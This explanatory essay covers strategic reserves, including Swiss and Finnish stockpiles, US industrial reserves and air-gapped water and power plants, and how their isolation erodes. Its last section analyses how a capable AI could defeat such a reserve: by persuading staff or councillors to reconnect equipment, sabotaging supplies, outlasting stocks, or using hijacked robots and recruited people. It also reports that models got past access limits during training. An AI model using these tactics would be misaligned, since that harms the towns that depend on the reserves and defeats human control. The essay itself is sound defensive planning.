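Swissinfo's *Swiss aviation fuel reserves below mandatory levels* reported that Switzerland had only 72 days of aviation fuel instead of the required 90. It was a bad time to buy more, because conflict in the Middle East had squeezed oil supplies. The shortfall came from the way the rules measure demand. The target is three months of average sales over the past three years, and new importers have three years to build up their share, so stocks grew more slowly than sales when demand for aviation fuel rose after the pandemic.

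### Finland's levy

In Finland the state has a larger role. Its National Emergency Supply Agency manages a fund of about €2 billion, most of it tied up in stocks. These include nine months' worth of grain and five of oil products, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*. The agency's *Finances* describes how it keeps the goods within normal supply chains, where companies swap old stock for new under contract, and monitors their quality and quantity. The storage locations are secret. The law requires companies to hold stocks of medicines, and the agency pays them interest on the money this ties up.

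Consumers have long paid for the fund through a small fee on energy. For years most of the money came from fossil fuels, at a fixed amount per litre or tonne, so inflation and falling fuel use both reduced the fee's real value. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that the fee's yearly revenue had almost halved in real terms since the early 2000s and no longer covered the cost of stockpiling. In 2025 the fee raised €36.4 million and stockpiling cost €40.0 million, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*.

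Some government agencies had set aside no money for critical functions, so the fund had also begun to pay for their projects and even for the salaries of officials at the national cyber security centre. A protected fund is safer from budget cuts than an ordinary grant, but any agency with a gap in its own budget is tempted to draw on it.

Under a change Parliament made in April 2026, the fee now falls mainly on electricity, and the state budget pays the agency's running costs. *The strategic stockpile fee included in the electricity tax will increase*, a notice from the electricity network company Caruna, gives the new rate as 0.085 cents per kilowatt-hour, up from 0.013. A household that uses 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year now pays €4.25 before tax instead of 65 cents. The National Emergency Supply Agency's *Funding* page puts the fee's expected revenue for 2027 at about €92 million, or roughly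 €16 per resident. At that rate the town of twenty thousand would raise about €330,000 a year, enough for its manual pumping station but little else.

The new fee is still a fixed amount per unit, so inflation will erode it again unless Parliament raises it from time to time.

### Why some reserves lasted

| Reserve | Everyday use | Source of money | Owner | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine tools | Loans to schools and contractors; the rest idle | Yearly federal budget | Federal government | Most at the largest depot needed repair by 1984 |
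| US packaged hospitals | None | Federal budget | Federal government | Support ended in the early 1970s |
| California's hospitals | None in a major disaster before 2020 | Yearly state budget | State government | Maintenance cut after five years; later broken up |
| Swiss compulsory stocks | Companies sell and replace the goods | Fees on imports or first sales | Private companies | Close to most targets, with some large gaps |
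| Finnish stocks | Companies trade old goods for new | Levy on energy | Mostly a state fund, with private partners | Large stocks, after years of weak funding |

Everyday use probably does the most to slow decay. A miller who has to sell the stored grain will notice damp in the warehouse long before an inspector does. Use also makes a reserve cheaper, because customers eventually pay for goods that would otherwise go to waste.

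Inspection alone does little to slow decay. Auditors and consultants wrote at least five reports on the American machine tools in eight years, but much of the equipment was still unfit for immediate use. They could recommend repairs but couldn't pay for them or require them. The Swiss office can enforce its contracts, and the guarantee funds give companies the money to comply.

A levy protects a reserve from the kind of cut California made, because legislators don't have to vote for the money each year. But the levy may not raise enough, as Finland found.

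The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Americans, though. Grain and diesel always have buyers, and this year's grain is much like last year's, but hardly anyone wants to buy a thirty-year-old milling machine or an unused field hospital. Finland and Switzerland may have lasting reserves partly because they chose goods that are easy to rotate. An industrial reserve would have to include some goods that are hard to rotate.

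### Whether capacity can be rotated

Regular production is the factory equivalent of rotation. If the power station in the earlier example ran every day and its staff repaired each fault as it appeared, it would have a 99.9% chance of working on any given morning. Running it one day a week would still give it a 99% chance, though the crew might not get enough practice.

A working factory also has to sell what it makes. Suppose the town's manual machine shop makes 1,000 parts a year at $150 each, and an automated supplier charges $100. Somebody has to cover the difference of $50,000 a year, or $2.50 per resident. If AI and better robots bring the supplier's price down to $40, the difference grows to $110,000. So keeping the shop in everyday use would cost more as AI improved, which is also when the town would have more reason to want a reserve.

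Switzerland's plastics stock shows the risk of storing materials without keeping the factories that use them. The country holds 81 tonnes of plastic granules and additives, enough for about 2.5 million disinfectant bottles. High costs have driven some packaging manufacturers out of the Swiss market, and nobody there makes plastic film or refuse sacks any more. When containers ran short during the COVID-19 pandemic, the country had enough granules but too little capacity to turn them into bottles.

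Governments can pay for capacity directly. Slides from the National Emergency Supply Agency (2025) list contracts for dedicated crisis capacity, for reserved production and for converting factories to other products. The National Audit Office of Finland also suggests using some of the central government's €5 billion in yearly purchases to keep important suppliers in business. This is a sensible way to support plants that make things the state already buys, such as medicines or uniforms.

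A Swiss-style guarantee fund could do the same for goods that private customers buy. Suppose an isolated insulin plant costs twice as much to run per dose as its automated rivals. If it makes 5% of the country's insulin, a fee of about 5% on the other 95% would cover the difference. The fee would also have to cover the spare equipment and ingredients the plant would need to increase production in an emergency. No country appears to have tried this for a plant isolated from networks.

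The United States tried renting out its spare capacity. GAO's *Maintaining Excess Capacity in DOD Industrial Reserve Facilities Costs the Government Millions* (1978) reports that the Defense Department had 131 industrial facilities in March 1977. The armed services could rent unused capacity to businesses. An earlier GAO audit found that contractors approved to use government-owned machines for their own commercial work were normally limited to 25% of the machine time. Some did commercial work without seeking approval. A limit makes sense because a machine booked with commercial orders may not be free in an emergency, but a very low limit leaves it idle for most of the year.

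Lending machines to schools was in some ways better than storing them. At the end of 1972 the national reserve had 7,921 machines on loan to 394 schools in 44 states. The schools maintained them, and students presumably learned to use them. The programme cost the government about $500,000 a year, compared with roughly $760,000 to store a similar number in ordinary warehouses. The military did not recall any of the machines for Vietnam, so nobody found out how quickly the schools would have returned them.

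A school workshop doesn't have to compete with an automated factory, because its main purpose is to train people. A town could keep its manual lathes at a technical college, have the students make spare parts for the waterworks, and leave the machines there in an emergency. The waterworks has no local rival, so it can run a pumping station by hand and add the cost to customers' bills. Drug plants and foundries have to sell in a wider market, so they would need a subsidy or a guaranteed buyer. Their managers would also be tempted to save money by connecting the plants to a network.

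## Why do isolated systems get reconnected?

Managers are more likely to approve several small connections to a reserve plant over the years, each of which saves money or solves a real problem, than to knowingly put the plant on the internet. Some connections don't get a manager's approval, because a supplier's technician can add one in an afternoon.

### Five reasons to connect a pump

Suppose the town has isolated all six of its pumping stations. The company that made the pump controllers is 300 kilometres away, and a repair visit costs $2,000 and takes two days. With a mobile modem in the control cabinet, a technician could often find the fault remotely in an hour. If a pump stops on a hot weekend, the manager has a strong reason to allow the modem, and little would prompt them to remove it after the repair.

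Remote monitoring saves much more, because it lets four or five people do the work of about 25. At $80,000 per worker, that saves about $1.6 million a year, or $80 per resident. A sensor can also save a pump by detecting a worn bearing early. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) counts predictive maintenance among the benefits of connecting, according to the news site DIGIT.

Software licences that the maker's server has to confirm also put pressure on operators to reconnect. An operator who sees that a licence expires the next day will probably connect the system to a network. The town can avoid this by buying a permanent offline licence, if the maker sells one.

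The waterworks also has to report its water quality to a regulator, and a power station has to tell the grid's dispatchers how much power it is producing. Staff can type in the figures but make mistakes, so the regulator may well prefer an automatic feed. A one-way link would be enough, but it costs more than an ordinary cable.

Finally, old controllers break, and their replacements come with network features. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, describes new controllers that contain a web server and can send data directly to cloud services. The technician who installs one can leave it off the network, but another technician can later connect it with just a cable.

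Sean McGurk, a former US cybersecurity official, told FedScoop that some companies had linked their control and office networks through a shared printer to save time and money.

Small risks add up when there are several reasons to connect and several sites. Suppose each of the five reasons has a 3% chance per year of leading somebody to connect a given station. The chance that one station is still isolated after t years is

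0.97^(5 × t),

which is 86% after one year and 22% after ten. The chance that all six stations are still isolated is 40% after one year and only 6% after three. The 3% is invented, but a manager who approves one modem at one station sees only a small part of the total risk.

### The modems of July 2026

Such modems have exposed American water utilities to attack. In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 water systems that were exposed to the internet, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). They most commonly went through a controller connected directly to a mobile modem. Many of the controllers had no firewall or gateway in front of them, according to Paganini's *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (2026).

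The attackers changed the controllers' passwords and network addresses, which locked the operators out. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). Others told customers to boil their water or had to run equipment by hand for some time. In August CISA said that none of the attacks had caused significant disruption.

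CISA (2026) warned even utilities with mature security that operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed undocumented modems, which routine scans may miss. The FBI and EPA also noticed that outside companies had set up similar networks for several of the victims, which could let an attacker reuse a successful attack. If a single contractor built a country's reserve plants, it could install the same kind of modem in all of them for convenience.

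### The dilemma of updates

An isolated controller misses security updates unless staff install them from memory sticks, which can carry malicious code. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners name both risks in the July 2026 CI Fortify guide, along with reduced visibility from outside. Reduced visibility presumably means that the specialists who normally watch the plant's network for intruders can no longer do so, and staff on site have to notice the signs themselves.

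An isolated plant has less need for frequent updates, because an attacker can't reach its security holes over a network. But a reserve that had skipped ten years of updates would be an unusually easy target if a technician added a modem, so staff who update it less often depend more on its isolation.

Connected equipment often misses its updates too. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025), in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks*, found internet-connected devices whose owners had left critical flaws unrepaired for years after disclosure. They suspect that owners put off repairs because they dislike the downtime and fear interrupting production. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) tracked more than 10,000 connected industrial devices for four years and found them continuously online and unpatched. The town would therefore lose fewer updates by isolating its pumps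 than it might expect.

How often to update depends on whether installing updates or going without them is riskier. If each memory stick has a 0.5% chance of bringing in something harmful, the chance of this happening at least once in ten years is about 45% with monthly updates and 5% with yearly ones. The town should probably update once a year at most, except to fix faults that could stop a pump or hurt somebody. It should also install the missing updates before any planned reconnection.

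Staff can make each update safer by installing it at one station first and waiting a few months, although this won't reveal a fault set to trigger later. The FBI and EPA recommend comparing the program in a controller with a known good copy. During the July attacks, at least one organisation discovered altered programs by noticing differences between its sites. Staff could make the same comparison across six identical pumping stations, as long as they didn't update all of them on the same day.

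### What inspectors found

The best-known figures on hidden connections date from May 2011, when McGurk, who then ran a cybersecurity centre at the Department of Homeland Security, testified to a U.S. House subcommittee. In hundreds of vulnerability assessments at private companies, he said, department staff had never found a control network that was separate from the company's business network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two, and as many as 250 in some extreme cases.

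The companies had volunteered for these assessments, so they were not a random sample and may have been more worried or more careful than most. The connections led to office networks, not necessarily to the internet. It is unclear how many of the companies had believed their control networks were separate. Still, if 11 connections was typical, a manager who knows of two should expect to find more.

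### What internet scans count

More recent figures come from companies that scan the internet. A scanner sends messages to a very large number of addresses and records which ones answer in a communication protocol that industrial equipment uses. The totals depend heavily on the method. Rodda and Mavroudis searched the records of the scanning service Shodan, and their search could have missed devices with unusual settings. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) uses data from another company, Censys, which completes a short exchange with each device to confirm the protocol. Umbelino, at the security company Bitsight, counts the different addresses that answer during a month. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) gives the company's own average.

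| Count | Period | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rodda and Mavroudis | 2025 | 15 protocols, through Shodan | 68,243 devices |
| Mladenov and colleagues | 2024 and early 2025 | 17 protocols, through Censys | About 150,000 addresses |
| Umbelino | 2025 | 15 protocols, different addresses per month | About 180,000 addresses |
| Censys | Early 2026 | Industrial services and tools | About 134,000 hosts |

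Some of these devices are decoys that security researchers set up to study attackers. Mladenov and colleagues estimated that decoys made up about 15% of their total in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025, which would leave roughly 110,000 to 130,000 real systems. Many of the real systems control heating and other building functions rather than factories or utilities. In Censys' *Research Report* (2024), more than half of some 40,000 exposed American devices were tied to building controls, and about 18,000 were more likely to be industrial.

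The scans also miss many devices, including those inside private networks or behind a router that hides them at one shared address. Some network owners ask scanning companies to leave them out, and Mladenov and colleagues did not cover IPv6, the newer address system. Mobile connections, on the other hand, are overcounted, because their addresses change often and a monthly count may include the same modem twice.

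The trend is unclear. Censys's total rose by about 4% from 2024 to early 2026. But Censys's *ICS & Iran, Part 2* reports that exposure of four kinds of equipment that had interested Iranian hackers fell by between 2.8% and 30.9% from June 2025 to March 2026. Perhaps owners disconnect equipment once they hear that hackers are attacking it.

None of these counts measures how often a true air gap fails. Most of the exposed devices may belong to owners who never tried to isolate them, and nobody knows how many plants did try. A plant could also lose its air gap through a link to the office network and never appear in a scan. To measure the failure rate, inspectors would have to choose plants at random from those that claim to be isolated, check each one for network connections every year, and publish how many had gained one. No such survey seems to exist.

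An exposed device can stay online even after someone finds it. Censys reports that about 70% of the exposed hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registered owner of the IP address is often the telephone company, so a researcher who finds a town's pump online may have no way to tell the town.

### Safeguards that last

The most durable safeguard is equipment without any network hardware, because a controller with no network port, radio or modem can't go online by accident. Such controllers are getting harder to buy, so the town would have to store spares. An old controller can still have a serial port, a simple socket for connecting it to a computer. Umbelino describes adapters that put serial equipment on a network, often with a default password or none.

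If a controller has a port, staff can still limit what an intruder could change. The FBI and EPA advise leaving the key switch in the position that blocks new programs. Staff should check the existing program first, because the switch would also keep a bad one in place.

Physical inspection finds unrecorded modems. An inspector opens each cabinet, compares it with a photograph from the previous visit and follows every cable to its end. In the earlier example with six stations, all six would be isolated about 66% of the time if inspectors removed every link once a year, and about 89% of the time if they did so every three months. Real inspectors would miss some links, especially radios built into other devices.

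Network tests are quicker and can run every day. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having devices try to send messages between the office network and the pumps, in both directions, and alerting staff if one gets through. Staff can also check routing tables, which list where network equipment should send data, for a path that shouldn't be there. These tests work well for finding a cable between the two networks, but they would probably miss a modem that bypasses the office network or a laptop that a technician connects for an hour each month.

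Somebody also needs the authority to refuse a connection. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) asks for a written business case for each new connection that names a senior risk owner and states whether the connection will make isolation harder in an incident. NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, the British version, adds that the case should cover the risks to obsolete equipment. Both deal with one connection at a time. A reserve also needs a named owner of the isolation as a whole, who keeps a list of every link and sets a date for removing each temporary one. If that person's bonus depends on lower running costs, they will probably approve new connections anyway. When the owner retires, the successor may not know why the plant was isolated.

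A legal ban on reconnection would help the owner refuse a supplier or regulator who wants a connection. The NCSC's January guidance stops short of a ban and presents its principles as goals, not minimum requirements, according to *Secure Connectivity for Operational Technology*, a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird. A ban should cover having connection equipment as well as using it, because an inspector can see a modem but can't easily tell whether somebody used it last month. The law would also have to change any reporting rule that requires a live connection, and pay for the inspectors. Even then, a crew with a broken pump and no technician nearby would be tempted to break the ban, so the town needs spare parts and a local repairer as much as it needs the law.

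### Why analog equipment stays disconnected longer

Reconnecting a digital controller may take one cable and a few minutes. A pump run by a float switch is harder to connect because the switch has no network port. To control the pump remotely, somebody would have to buy a controller, a modem and an electrically operated switch, then rewire the motor cabinet. The work would need a budget and probably a few days, which gives the person responsible for the isolation time to object. The new equipment would also be obvious at the next inspection.

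Sensors added later can undo this advantage. Suppose the town adds a battery-powered level sensor that sends the tank's reading to a phone. The float switch still controls the pump, so an outsider can only falsify the reading. But operators may stop visiting the tank and lose the habit of reading the gauge. After a few false alarms, somebody suggests a relay so that the person on duty can start the pump from home. Once the relay is installed, the pump can be controlled remotely, even though the float switch is still there.

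Old wiring doesn't prove that an instrument is analog. HART-IP, one of the protocols Mladenov and colleagues searched for, is for smart instruments that send digital data over analog wires. So an inspector has to check the device at each end of the wire.

Even stockpiles can become connected in this way. A store of diesel needs no electronics, but many owners fit automatic gauges to their tanks. Bitsight found thousands of these gauges online, most of them without a password. In March 2026 Jordan's cybersecurity centre said it had stopped an attack on the system that manages the country's wheat silos. According to Umbelino, the attackers, whom officials linked to Iran, had tried to spoil the strategic reserve by changing the temperature controls.

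The town could measure its diesel with a dipstick. If it wants remote readings from the water tank, the sensor should have its own battery and no wire to the pump's switch. An operator should still read the gauge by eye every week.

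## Could a capable AI defeat the reserve?

A sufficiently capable AI system could defeat the reserve even if every plant stayed disconnected. It could talk staff into helping it, tamper with supplies before the crisis, cut off deliveries, or send machines or people to the site. Its chances would depend on its intelligence and on how much physical work machines can do without people. Machines can do very little alone for now, which is the main reason to think a reserve could work.

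Campbell reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) that OpenAI stopped letting its most advanced models use the internet during training after its models repeatedly got past limits on their access. The reserve is for an emergency in which such limits have failed.

### Influence over staff and officials

An AI system could try to defeat the reserve by persuading an operator to plug in a network cable, or a town council to stop paying for the manual pumping station. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although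 the debaters had chosen the policies and been paid to prepare. After being coached against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

The advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. But those debaters still moved opinions by almost 10 points, so an AI slowed to human pace would still be dangerous. The waterworks could go further by having operators act only on a short list of authenticated orders and never discuss them over the radio, which would leave an outsider very little room to argue.

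Agreeing with a policy is also much easier than breaking a safety rule at work. The fourth experiment came closest to testing behaviour, by letting people give some of a £1 bonus to charity. An AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The money was real, but participants could lose at most £1, while an operator who reconnects the pumps could lose a job and endanger a town.

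The effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again after a median of ten months. An AI system would therefore have to keep talking to people, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a persuasive system still has to reach its target. It might never reach an operator in an isolated pump house, but it could reach a councillor who uses an AI assistant every day. Reserves often lose their budgets in years without an emergency, so a proposal to save $336,000 a year on manual pumping would look normal to the councillor.

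Persuasion may also fail or expose the attacker, and requiring several people to authorise an action makes it harder still, as the RAND researchers Vermeer and Heitzenrater point out in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*. Suppose an AI system has a 20% chance of persuading any one person, and that half of those who refuse report the attempt. If three named people must all agree to reconnect the waterworks, and the system tries all three, its chance of success is

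0.2^3 = 0.8%,

while the chance that somebody reports it is

1 − 0.6^3 ≈ 78%.

The rule for reconnection has to name the people who can authorise it. If any two of the town's 25 operators could do so, and the AI approached all 25, it would have about a 97% chance of finding two who agreed. Someone would almost certainly report the attempt, but perhaps only after the cable was connected.

These figures assume that each person decides independently. If there is a 5% chance of a fake emergency good enough to convince everyone, the risk is at least 5% no matter how many people have to sign. A second source of information, such as a courier from the next town, would help more than a fourth signature.

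### Faults in the supplies

Stuxnet showed that people can sabotage machinery behind an air gap. There seems to be no public case of an AI system sabotaging industrial supplies on its own initiative, but AI systems are gaining opportunities to do so as companies use them to write control software and manage orders.

Testing finds widespread faults much more easily than rare ones. Suppose the town buys 1,000 bearings and 20 of them are bad. If staff test 100, they have an 88% chance of finding at least one bad bearing. If only one is bad, the chance is 10%. An ordinary manufacturing problem usually affects many items, whereas a saboteur could choose a single part that matters. The town can reduce this risk by buying from two makers and making sure no pump depends on one irreplaceable part.

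Rotation prevents decay, but it also replaces old stock with goods from factories that rely more on AI each year. The town must rotate insulin and diesel because they spoil. Steel bar, manual lathes and gauge blocks keep for decades, so the town should not replace them once it has checked them. It should also keep printed drawings and instructions from before the chosen date rather than switch to newer copies, because a wrong dimension in a file could spoil every shaft the shop makes.

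### Running out of inputs

An AI system with enough time could wait for the reserve's supplies to run out. A plant can run only until its first essential input is gone. If the waterworks has enough salt for a year, diesel for 450 days and pump oil for 60 days, it will last 60 days. Planners who report the average of their stocks would miss this shortage, but an opponent who could see the purchase records would notice it.

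At present, though, waiting would also be difficult for the AI system, because people still run the mines, factories and power stations it depends on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluator METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, debate when this will change. Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as AI systems and robots that could keep growing their population if every human died, and she thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

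One of their disagreements is about tacit knowledge. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. An AI system that lost its human workers could have the same trouble. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that very capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

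Cotra and Lee also disagree about how many people an AI system would need before it was fully self-sufficient. Cotra raises the possibility of a few thousand, working alongside millions of robots and following instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks it would need at least millions, because so many small jobs around the world, such as those at a mine in Chile, need someone on site.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, treats progress towards self-sufficient AI as an implicit measure of how much leverage people are losing. But people can use that leverage only if they can get by without working. Miners and electricians whose water, food and medicine come through systems the AI controls can't refuse to work for long. A reserve would let them hold out, and if Lee is right, that could be one of its most valuable functions. But if the AI needs only a few thousand workers, it could look after them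 and ignore everybody else.

### Robots and recruited people

A fence may not stop a hijacked robot, because the robot may already work inside it. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) call this a robotics insider threat and warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They add that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, few people might be able to fix the damage. They recommend, among other things, building robots for specialised tasks and banning the riskiest combinations of abilities. The town could keep general-purpose robots out of its reserve plants.

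Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but Cotra and Lee don't think these can replace people yet. Lee says dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking something up without crushing it is difficult because it takes exactly the right force. It would be even harder for a robot to get into an unfamiliar building while people tried to stop it.

Lee doubts that humanoid robots are close to matching the human hand or to working for long without repairs. Cotra thinks software is their main limitation. If she is right, an update could make robots already sold far more capable, and the town would have little warning.

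An AI system could already try to recruit people by paying or deceiving them. A locked door and neighbours who recognise strangers would stop some of them, but a waterworks can't hold off an armed group. An open attack would at least give leaders strong evidence of a takeover, which they would otherwise lack when deciding about a shutdown. If AI systems controlled a country's automated armed forces, no civilian reserve could survive a determined attack.

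### The dispute over superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humanity would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls trying to counter or contain one "a dicey affair". Their argument doesn't depend on a particular plan of attack, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without being able to predict any of its moves.

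Yudkowsky had earlier tested a small part of this by playing an AI locked in a box and trying to talk a volunteer into letting it out. He often succeeded, but not always. The games show that an intelligent person can sometimes talk someone out of a firm intention to refuse. Each game involved only one gatekeeper, so they are weak evidence of what would happen with three people who have to agree.

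Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that even a superintelligence has to obey physics and mathematics. They imagine an AI called AIvan that tries to read messages between two people, Alice and Bob. As AIvan becomes more capable, the defenders take their keys offline, shield their equipment from radio signals, switch to post-quantum encryption and finally use a one-time pad. Each step requires more time or effort from AIvan and makes detection more likely. Vermeer and Heitzenrater don't promise perfect protection, and they present the argument as a hypothesis that researchers still have to formalise and test.

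Even people who think hardening the world against AI takeover is difficult but worth trying have found the RAND list of safeguards weak. Human attackers have already got past air gaps and stolen cryptographic keys. Engineers would also need years to check and recheck each safeguard, and AI might improve faster than that.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A one-time pad is unbreakable, but a superintelligence could ignore it and look for the easiest other way in. Limits on individual routes therefore don't establish a limit on what it could do across all of them. But the chess comparison assumes that both players can make any legal move from the start. An AI system that needs people to move objects has far fewer options, and it may have to reveal itself to gain more.

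The reserve also protects only industry. A superintelligence that attacked people directly, for example with a new disease, could leave every pump in working order with nobody to run it. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what such a system could do, the reserve would make almost no difference.

Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if their numbers and resources came to rival those of human civilisation. This case is more useful to planners than that of a superintelligent AI, because such systems would still need time, materials and somebody's help.

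### Where a reserve would help

Each safeguard is useful only until AI systems gain the ability to defeat it. For instance, cutting off the grid becomes less effective once robots can maintain solar panels and batteries, and almost useless once they can also mine and refine the materials for new ones.

Cotra's post on Planned Obsolescence defines three stages in the automation of a sector. A sector reaches adequacy when machines can produce something, however little, with no human labour. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow production more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Historically, no major sector has reached even adequacy, since removing all the workers has always stopped production.

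The table applies the scale to AI production, which includes chips, chip plants, power stations and everything else AI systems run on. The entries are judgements.

| Ability of the AI | Below adequacy: production stops without people | Between adequacy and supremacy | Supremacy: people only get in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at breaking into networks, unreliable at long plans | Helps: the town can outlast a shutdown | Helps, if robots can't reach the plants | This combination is unlikely |
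| Equal to leading experts, with millions of copies | Helps, if staff refuse to cooperate and stocks last | Only delays: the AI can wait longer than the town | Useless if the AI wants it gone |
| Far beyond any group of people | Only delays, and useless if the AI can do without human help | Probably useless | Useless |

Today's systems belong in the first column, probably between the first two rows. They have outdone experts at persuasion and some kinds of research, but they would stop working if people stopped maintaining the machines. Cotra forecasts that the world is more likely than not to leave that column by about 2036. A reserve that took five years to build would then be useful against a takeover for about five years. Under Lee's forecast, it could be useful for several decades. Either forecast is a reason to start with measures the town can complete in a year, such as drills, printed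 drawings and stocks of parts. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* similarly concludes that people have to develop the tools for a crisis long before it starts.

The reserve only postpones the loss unless people outside the town use the delay, for example to find hidden copies of the AI system or get help from another country.

### Secrecy or testing

An AI system can't easily attack a plant it doesn't know about, so secrecy seems attractive. The trouble is that a secret plant is hard to test. Suppose an attacker destroys a publicly known power station half the time and never finds a secret one. If staff leave the secret station untouched for ten years so that nobody notices it, it has about a 2% chance of starting, by the earlier calculation. The known station, with tests and repairs every three months, has at least a

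0.5 × 0.9 = 45%

chance of surviving and starting. Even perfect secrecy would be a bad bargain at that price.

A reserve is unlikely to stay completely secret. Its plants need deliveries, wages and planning permission, which leave records that an AI system could search far faster than a human spy could. Local residents know where facilities such as waterworks are. A reserve also has to be known about to deter anyone.

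The town should rely on secrets that staff can replace in a day, such as authentication tables and shift rotas, and assume that an opponent knows the rest. It could publish whether each test succeeded but hold back the details of a fault until somebody has fixed it. Staff should also write their emergency plans on paper or an offline computer, because drafting them with an online AI assistant would reveal them to an AI.

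### One site or many

A single large plant is easier to guard, but losing it would eliminate the whole reserve. Suppose a well-guarded plant has a 20% chance of being put out of action, while each of ten small ones has a 40% chance. If the country can manage with any three of the ten, it has a 98.8% chance of keeping enough capacity, compared with 80% for the single plant.

That advantage depends on the plants failing independently. If there is also a 25% chance of a shared fault that stops all ten, such as a defective controller that they all bought from the same supplier, the figure drops to 74% and the large plant is the better choice. The small plants therefore need different equipment and contractors from one another, which makes them more expensive to build and repair.

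Dispersal is most useful against physical attack, because an AI system needs robots or recruits at every site. It does less against persuasion and malicious software, which an AI system can copy with almost no effort. More sites also mean more staff for an AI system to approach. Each plant should have its own codes, so that one disloyal or deceived employee can't open the others.

Water, power and repairs suit dispersal because towns need them locally anyway. Insulin doesn't, since one small plant can supply 10 million people. Two plants that each had a 40% risk of failure would both fail 16% of the time, hardly better than one well-guarded plant with a 20% risk. Building one good plant and spreading the finished insulin among clinics would probably be wiser. If each clinic held a year's supply, the country would have a year to repair the plant or build another.
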